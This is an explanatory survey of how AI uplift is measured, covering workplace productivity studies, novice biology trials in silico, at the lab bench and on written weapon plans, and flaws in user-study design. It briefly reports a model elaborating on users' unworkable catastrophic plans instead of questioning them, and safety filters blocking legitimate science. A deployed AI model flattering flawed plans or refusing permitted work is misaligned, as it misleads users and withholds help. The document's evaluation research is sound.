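
A company that buys a new tool usually first fits it into its old way of working, which keeps f small in the bottleneck formula. Reorganising the work can raise f, but employees first have to learn the tool, agree on rules and change who does what. Measured productivity stagnates or dips while a company makes these investments and rises only later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. A trial that lasts a few weeks may include the time spent on these investments but end before productivity rises.

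Grudin describes a voice messaging system that failed when a company first introduced it but succeeded after the company removed the alternative, its telephone receptionists. Early and later evaluations of the same software would have produced opposite results. The same model also became more useful to the Thai clinics once specialists reviewed the rejected images. *Generative AI in Action* accordingly advises companies to treat introducing AI as a process design problem.

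In Danish workplaces where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. Some of this difference may exist because enthusiastic employers attract enthusiastic workers. Even in the workplaces that took all three measures, earnings didn't change.

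Humlum and Vestergaard think some organisations may be at the bottom of a J-curve. Their records end in December 2024, only two years after ChatGPT's release, and models have improved greatly since. Of the new AI-related tasks workers described, 26% involved integrating chatbots into the workplace, which should take less time once the systems are in place. But the 35% that involved reviewing output and compliance may continue as long as people use the tools. A J-curve could also be used to explain any disappointing result, because a tool that will never help looks the same at first as one that will help later. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same workplaces for years and measure what they produce.

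Longer studies can also reveal drawbacks that a short one would miss. In the customer support study, the best agents followed the AI's suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if these agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the AI will have less to learn from and may handle new problems less well.

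## Biology trials: from test scores to the laboratory bench

Good answers about biology may do little for someone at a laboratory bench, just as saving time on one task may do little for a workplace. AI developers and governments want to know how much such answers help, because the knowledge that helps a student could also help someone make a biological weapon. They worry most about novices, because few people have the training to attempt such a weapon, and a model that made up for missing training would enlarge that group. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview sets a threshold that a model crosses if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic effects.

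### Why test scores stood in for trials

A low benchmark score used to help rule out a serious risk, because a model that scored below experts was unlikely to turn a novice into one. A post published by METR (2026), written by a senior author of the main laboratory trial described below, explains why this no longer works. In early 2025, models began to overtake specialists on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could succeed with the model's help, because the novice still has to get the knowledge out of the model and use it.

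Scores have since risen further. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model it had previously tested on several biology benchmarks. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. The recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

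Trials with people could fill the gap, but they take much longer than a release schedule allows. According to the METR post, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. The laboratory trial needed four people's full attention for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money was a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks.

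### Novices answering the test questions

The simplest kind of trial is to give novices the benchmark's own questions and let some of them use models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer ("in silico"). Participants with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The control group could search the web but could not use AI. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

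Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the results section labels the interval as an odds ratio, and the accuracy figures are consistent with that label. The odds of a correct answer rose from 5/95 to 17/83, a factor of about 3.9, and rounding in the two percentages can explain the difference from 4.16. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The uplift is large by either measure, but novices with models still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

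The scores on individual tests show how assisted novices compared with the models alone and with experts. (A dash means that the paper's main text gives no figure.)

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) | 0.310 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | – | 0.222 |
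| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.325 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | 0.605 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. This doesn't make the novices experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI. An expert with a model might have done much better.

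On most tests, the best model alone outscored novices who had several models to choose from. The meta-analyses found the same lack of synergy. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants were also far too confident, scoring about 45% with models and 35% without when they said they were 100% confident.

The clear exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on which novices with models beat even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the test conditions may also explain the result. A few participants found questions from this test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Participants could also search the web and compare answers, while the models alone received one standard prompt.

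Models gave no uplift on one task, a long virology problem for which the researchers provided every participant with the most important paper. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, which is not a significant difference. People who already have the right source may gain less from a model, but this result is hard to interpret because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

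The study's main weakness is its small number of participants. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47, who could program, typically did one coding task each. The results therefore cover many questions but depend heavily on how ten people happened to use the models.

### From the screen to the laboratory

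None of these participants touched any equipment. In December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reported a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, attempted a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one without. The paper gives totals of four and three after a second attempt, although its description of the control group's second attempts implies two rather than three. Experts helped people who got stuck. With only five people per group, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

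Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial for the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

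All participants first took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a control group with only the internet. The models had their safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

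The main outcome, set in advance, was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus), which very few participants did.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

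The 95% interval for the first risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that participants count as finishing only if they succeed at every core task, and with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. The researchers had planned for far more people to finish, so the trial also had little statistical power.

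Single tasks produced more successes to compare. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, all but DNA assembly, but none of the differences was significant among all participants. Cell growth was the closest to significance (p = 0.059), and people with models also achieved it about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell growth was significant (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit. The more common two-sided test would roughly double both p-values, putting the second at about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

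### What the pooled results add

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For example, if 20% of novices succeed at such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% would succeed with AI models, and anything from 15% to 52% is plausible. They put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5%.

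The pooled analysis is better evidence of a modest benefit than the main result, but it is easier to doubt. The researchers decided on it after seeing how few people had finished, and its estimate depends on an assumption about how similar the tasks are, though other versions of the statistical model gave similar estimates. The trial shows no sign that the AI models made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed.

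People with models also got further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without them on every step except the last step of DNA assembly. The results for these steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. The researchers' analysis of how far each person got accounts for this, and it gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped people progress.

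How much this matters depends on how much time people have. The trial stopped after eight weeks. If it had continued, someone who was further along by then might have finished sooner than the others, or might have stayed stuck at the same difficult step as everyone else.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models increasingly doubted that the models had helped, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so general discouragement is unlikely to explain the growing doubt. Both also rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. These novices saw their experiments fail, which may have made the models' limits easier to notice than they were for the METR developers, who continued to believe in a speedup that they hadn't had.

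The result surprised experts too. Before seeing it, biologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. They also said they would associate fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Even a disappointing trial can therefore help governments by giving them a baseline for judging the next one.

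### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

Many readers took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge matters, meaning the practical skill people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. On this view, the models could explain a procedure well, but explanations can't teach steady hands or a feel for when cells look unhealthy. The popularity of YouTube fits this reading, because videos show movements that text can only describe. If this reading is right, better models will help novices only a little until someone finds a better way to convey practical skill.

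But one result from the trial counts against it. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group managed it with no teacher and no AI. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on novices' lack of practice as a barrier.

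*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked for the point at which participants had failed. The researchers read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on DNA assembly. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose components from a list and pick a method for combining them. They could do this on a computer, so a model should have been able to help.

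In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong components. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right components but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did.

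The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) from the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That figure is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly say that nobody can know whether those with a wrong plan would have failed at the bench anyway.

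These numbers partly support both sides of the dispute. At least 31 people failed before practical skill could affect the outcome, and the conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so hands-on skill was a barrier, though a smaller one than it first seemed.

The reanalysis also changes what the trial implies about benchmarks. In the Oxford health trial, the models could usually identify a relevant diagnosis, but it got lost in their conversations with participants. On DNA assembly, the models themselves often gave the wrong answer, despite their excellent scores on biology tests. Hong and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A benchmark that tested models on choices like these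 might have predicted the failure without any participants.

Poor use of the models may have contributed. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, even though an image could have helped them find out what had gone wrong. Heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, but this is only weak evidence that extra use doesn't help, since people who were stuck had more reason to ask for help.

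### Better advice is not yet measured uplift

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes mid-2025 models made. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better. Poor wording prevented many right answers in both the Oxford trial and ChatBench, so this improvement could matter as much as the first. The researchers think a new trial might find greater uplift, which seems likely.

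It is still a prediction, because the models have been replaced but nobody has repeated the eight-week laboratory trial. In the accounting formula for assisted performance, better advice raises c, the probability that the conversation yields a right answer. The novice still has to recognise the good advice, follow it and carry out the work.

Of the 12 people with models who succeeded at DNA assembly in the trial, at most four completed all three core tasks, so at least eight failed at least one of the others. If better advice doubled the success rate at DNA assembly and changed nothing else, completion of the whole workflow would rise from about 5% to about 10%, assuming success at one task doesn't depend on success at another. Better advice on every task would raise it more, and a model that also saved people time might give them more attempts. We would need a trial to find out which of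 these is closest to the truth.

Newer benchmarks come closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. This benchmark could reveal the kind of mistake that the SecureBio and RAND researchers found in old conversations. But it has no human participants, so it can't measure uplift either.

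### Trials that end with a written plan

A dangerous plan can't be tested by carrying it out, so some researchers ask participants to write one and have experts judge it. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported one of the largest trials of this kind, with 527 non-experts and four hazard areas. They matched each participant to a hazard area based on the participant's studies, and tried to balance experience with language models across three groups. One group had only a search engine, one had a language model from the start, and one planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. At least four experts rated each plan without knowing whether the participant had used a model.

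To count as material uplift, an improvement on at least one of the experts' ratings had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The experts also judged how often the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD.

| Hazard area | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
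| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model's instructions were at expert level about equally often in the chemical and radiological areas, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as material uplift. Judging the instructions alone would not have revealed this difference. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas.

The model may still have been useful where the last column is "No". The trial had about 45 people per group and corrected for testing many ratings at once, so it could miss a small benefit. A model that helped only with revision would also fail the test, however much it helped. In at least one area, the effects on new plans and on revised plans were significant and went in opposite directions. Amazon added safeguards before release, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the company tested it again.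 The ratings are educated guesses, because nobody carried out the plans.

Anthropic's trials for Claude Mythos Preview used people with much more training. Biologists with PhD-level knowledge but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the attempt.

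The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the six people in a control group who had only the internet. Ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, but the best procedure had two critical failures. The model working alone averaged 4.0 in five attempts, so there is no sign that the biologists improved on the model's own results.

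Counting critical failures also helps explain why high test scores can coincide with few successes at the bench. Suppose advice is right 95% of the time at each of 18 critical points, and mistakes at different points are unrelated. The score would be 95% on a benchmark that graded each point separately, but someone who followed all the advice would get every point right only about 40% of the time.

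In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop a catastrophic scenario. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea instead of questioning it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Novices, who have the most to gain from a model's knowledge, are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

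### Deciding before the next trial

The September system card says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses the threshold for helping people with basic training. Anthropic therefore treats its strongest models as if they did, and applies filters and access controls. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This avoids waiting a year for an answer, but filters can block legitimate scientific questions, and without new trials, nobody learns whether the precautions are too strict or not strict enough.

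The METR post proposes running large laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check the models released in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. The post limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. A company can change the filters on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back a model people have already downloaded.

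## How a user study can itself mislead

Running large laboratory trials twice a year would help companies and governments only if the trials were reliable. When a benchmark and a trial disagree, the trial may be the one at fault, even though it measures what people achieved. HCI researchers learned this in the 1990s, when two of them re-examined some of the field's best-known experiments.

### Five influential experiments with serious flaws

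In the early 1990s, software companies could look for faults in an interface by watching people use it (user testing) or by asking specialists to check it against a list of rules of thumb (heuristic evaluation), among other methods. Five experiments published between 1991 and 1993 compared methods like these, and their results shaped the advice practitioners received. *Damaged Merchandise?* (Gray and Salzman, 1998) examined the designs of all five experiments and found serious problems in each.

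Most of the experiments had too few participants. Gray and Salzman use "Wildcard" for a person who is far better or worse than average. One Wildcard can decide which method wins in a group of three, but makes much less difference in a group of 20. Some researchers skipped statistical tests and judged by eye whether a difference was real. They also mixed advice from their professional experience with their findings, so a reader who skipped to the conclusions couldn't tell which claims the experiment supported.

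The choice of measure was an even bigger problem. Four of the five experiments counted how many problems each method found, but a fault that a specialist names may never bother a user, so the counts could include false alarms as successes. Gray and Salzman describe two experiments in which R. W. Bailey's team checked this. In the first, heuristic evaluation had found 29 problems in a program. People worked faster after the team fixed just two problems it had noticed while watching users, and a version with all 29 problems fixed was no better. The second experiment, with a different style of interface and 43 listed problems, had the same result. However, the first experiment had only five users per version, so it could have missed a modest improvement, and some real faults may not slow people down.

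In *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, Mackay welcomed the critique but replied that no single study can rule out every fault. Laboratory experiments are controlled but artificial, while field studies are realistic but hard to control. Mackay therefore recommends studying the same question with methods that have different weaknesses. For example, in Mackay's own test of a tutor for a text editor, a hidden experimenter watched one of two users and sent advice that fitted what that person was doing. The other user got the same message at the same moment, when it was usually irrelevant. People learned the commands equally well either way, but all except one enjoyed the relevant advice and disliked the random kind. Someone looking only at test scores would have chosen the random tutor because it was cheaper.

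### Too few successes to compare

Small samples are still a problem in AI trials, and even a trial with many participants can be too small to detect an effect if hardly anyone succeeds. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 5 of the 76 people in the control arm (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The table shows how likely a trial of that size was to detect various true effects. The calculation uses the standard approximate formula and a one-sided 5% test, and assumes a true completion rate of 6.6% without models.

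| True success rate with models | Ratio to control arm | Chance of detection with 76 per arm | People per arm for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 1.42 | 15% | about 1,190 |
| 13.2% | 2 | 39% | about 250 |
| 20% | 3 | 79% | 78 |
| 33% | 5 | over 99% | 28 |

The models would have had to roughly triple the success rate, to about 20%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial of this size would miss a true doubling about six times in ten. The ratio in the first row is Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical task, and detecting an effect that small would take more than 2,000 people.

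Whether the trial was too small therefore depends on the smallest effect it needed to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and ask for a 95% chance of detecting it. At this baseline, that takes about 47 people per arm, so Active Site had more than enough. If a doubling would also matter, the trial needed to be much larger.

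Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. The 95% interval for the risk ratio in Active Site's trial ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can rule out a fivefold increase in success from using the models, but not a doubling.

The study had low power mainly because the whole workflow was so hard that almost everyone failed, with or without models (a floor effect). In the cell-growing task, 55% of the control arm succeeded, so the same number of participants gave an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 75%, only 1.35 times the control rate.

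*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot, by contrast recommends a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a task that most people can do unaided leaves little room for improvement. But with a very hard task, a trial of ordinary size can detect only very large effects. The paper's more useful suggestion is to split a procedure into segments and let everyone attempt each one, including people who failed the segment before. Later segments then produce more successes to compare, though the trial no longer shows how many people could have completed the whole procedure alone.

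### Control groups that already use AI

In March 2026, Anthropic randomly gave access to its own coding agent, Claude Code, to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted such agents. It followed them and a control group for six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 42% of the researchers given access used AI for data analysis, but so did 35% of the control group. For data cleaning, the figures were 34% and 25%.

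Such a small difference in use can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI makes everyone who uses it 50% more productive. If 42% of one group and 35% of the other use it, the first group will produce only about 3% more. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in output by the difference in use, as Cui and colleagues did in their analysis of Copilot. But dividing by 0.07 also multiplies the random error by about 14. The correction assumes that access affected only whether people used AI, not which AI they used. A control participant who asked an ordinary chatbot for help with an analysis counts as a user, although a coding agent might have helped more.

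The problem grew during the trial, as regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. Researchers can't solve it by comparing people who chose to adopt agents with people who didn't. Early adopters in the survey produced more research, but they may have been more productive anyway.

### Models that change or go out of date

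*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep the same model version throughout a trial. If the model is updated partway through, early and late participants will have used different tools. But a fixed version may be obsolete by the time the results come out, as happened in the Oxford health trial and the Active Site trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using old trials to predict the uplift from new models. Researchers would fit a formula that relates models' benchmark scores to the uplift measured in trials, then apply it to the new model's scores. They would run another trial only as a spot check or when the formula predicted a worrying result. This would save a lot of time, but fitting the formula requires trials of many models on comparable tasks, and few exist. The formula could also fail when a new model differs from the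 old ones in something the benchmarks don't measure, such as whether it asks users for missing facts.

### What participants know and what they stand to gain

Participants in a user study always know whether they have a chatbot, whereas a drug trial can hide who is getting the drug by giving the control group a dummy pill. People without a chatbot may become discouraged, which makes the AI look better, or try harder to prove they don't need it, which makes it look worse. Active Site's control group became more convinced over time that models would have helped, and some of them may have tried less hard as a result.

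When a study compares two versions of a tool, researchers can keep participants from knowing which version they have. Smith and Kantor secretly gave some people worse search results, and ChatBench did not name its chatbots. Researchers can also keep graders from knowing who had AI. Gray and Salzman recommend several independent raters who know neither the participants nor their groups, and who see the work in random order. Active Site and Amazon both used blind grading. It works better for cell samples than for written plans, because a grader may recognise a chatbot's style in the writing.

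Participants also know that someone is watching them. One of the developers in METR's first trial wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that in everyday work they lost many of the gains from AI to time on social media. The developer would look at something else while a prompt was running and continue long after it had finished. This happened much less during the study, so for people with this habit, a trial could make AI look more useful than it is on an ordinary day.

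People in user studies often have little incentive to do well. ChatBench participants could earn at most $1.20 for right answers on top of their $5 fee, and those in the Oxford trial did not have the headache they were asking about. METR paid its developers by the hour, so finishing sooner earned them nothing extra. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A bored participant might copy the AI's answer without thinking, which helps if the AI is good, or might leave out facts the AI needs, which hurts. For misuse, the concern is a determined attacker, who may persist much longer than a paid volunteer.

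Some researchers deal with poor motivation by analysing only the people who kept attending. In Active Site's trial, the benefit for growing cells was statistically significant only in this group. Restricting the analysis this way can undo the random assignment if access to AI affects who stays. That probably didn't happen here, since 83% of people with AI access and 84% of the control group attended regularly.

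### Counting the wrong result

In Anthropic's trial, the social scientists with Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Whether the agent appears to help therefore depends on which result a report includes. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the researchers may still publish papers from the extra projects, or they may abandon them.

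Software work is just as hard to measure, and two entries in METR's *Notes* show how easy measures can overstate what AI contributes. In the first, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automated tests in a popular benchmark. A user study that counted a task as finished once the tests passed could also count work that maintainers would reject. In the second, Thomas Kwa discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but much less than eightfold.

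People also take on different work when they have AI. In May 2026, METR distinguished uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and showed that the three can differ substantially. Suppose an agent lets a developer build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20, a twentyfold speedup on a new task. But if the dashboard is worth only two hours of the developer's usual work, the developer would never have built it by hand, and the real gain is one hour.

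Workers seem to notice this difference. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. Respondents recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when that trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but METR advises scepticism about the size of the survey estimates.

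### METR's second developer trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer AI tools had changed the result of its first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. The new trial included 57 open-source developers with a median of 10 years' experience, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. As before, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

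| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but their intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, mainly because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

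Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Lower pay probably also put people off, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Withholding even one such task can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%, and a tenth that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. AI cuts the total time for all ten by about half, but if the developer withholds the tenth, the trial will show a saving of only 5%.

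METR judged other problems less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. If people abandon the longest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who used agents found it hard to record their time, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. Counting the whole period as time spent on the first task makes working with AI look slower than it is. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI.

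METR's argument assumes that AI helps most on the tasks where developers expect it to, yet developers in the first trial expected a speedup and got a slowdown. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This gives the assumption some support, since developers' expectations seem to be somewhat informative about where AI helps. Including the withheld tasks would probably have raised the estimate, but nobody can tell by how much, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

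METR considered several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more people would refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. METR has also analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code, so that it could estimate an upper limit on the gains from AI without needing a control group.

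The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes another way to avoid asking anyone to work without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes unaided and measure only the time with AI. The post estimates the cost at about $10,000 per new model, for 50 tasks that average an hour each with AI. This is cheap enough to repeat often, but any error in the estimated times also distorts the speedup. If a task estimated at 80 hours would actually take 40, and someone with AI finishes in 10, the study will report an eightfold speedup instead of a fourfold one. The design works better for comparing models on the same tasks, because the error then affects every model equally.

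### Two models on one task

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* argues that nobody is likely to repeat METR's original measurements now that AI tools are so common. METR has since piloted a design in which everyone has AI, described in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and spent eight hours making a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

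This design avoids the main problems of the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to refuse to take part. Everyone does the same task, so participants can't withhold tasks. METR also counted only active human work, which reduces confusion about what to record while an agent is running.

But the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as working unaided, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.75 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 made them only about a third faster than working unaided. The pilot would find the same 1.8-fold difference in both cases. A company can use that figure directly to decide whether to upgrade, but a government can't use it to measure what AI has added to human ability.

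The choice of task also limits what the result shows. Speeding up a script is easy to measure and suits an agent that can try many changes, while much research consists of deciding what to work on. The measured speedup depends on the eight-hour mark, too. If people with Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after five hours, the comparison at that level of performance would have been 4.4 hours against five, a speedup of only 1.1 times.

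### Proposed standards

Most of these faults have known remedies, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* collects many of them in its 33 guidelines. For example, it advises researchers to consider how participants influence one another when deciding what to randomize. If pupils in the same class share a chatbot's answers, researchers should assign whole classes to work with or without AI, because otherwise the control pupils benefit too. This protects the comparison but leaves fewer independent units, as in the Maryland trial, where 2,379 students had only 30 instructors. The guidelines also recommend monitoring whether participants follow the rules and stating which people, tasks and model versions the conclusion covers.

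Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and work. The interviewees described many of the problems above, including models that changed quickly and control groups whose ordinary tools kept improving. They also found that participants' skill at using AI varied widely. If a trial doesn't measure this skill, researchers can't tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or weak prompting. Training everyone first, as Active Site did with its four-hour course, reduces the problem but makes participants less like ordinary users.

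Besides their three conditions (people alone, AI alone and people with AI), Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance how much training participants get, which extra tools the model has, and whether people can practise with it, since each could change the uplift. They would also have government AI institutes register each study's plan before it starts, with restricted access to sensitive details, so that researchers couldn't choose the most favourable outcome after seeing the data.

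*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say what results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. Its full standard covers only benchmarks, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance for human uplift trials. But setting such criteria beforehand would improve any trial, because an experimenter who has said that a threefold increase would be alarming can't later dismiss it as minor.

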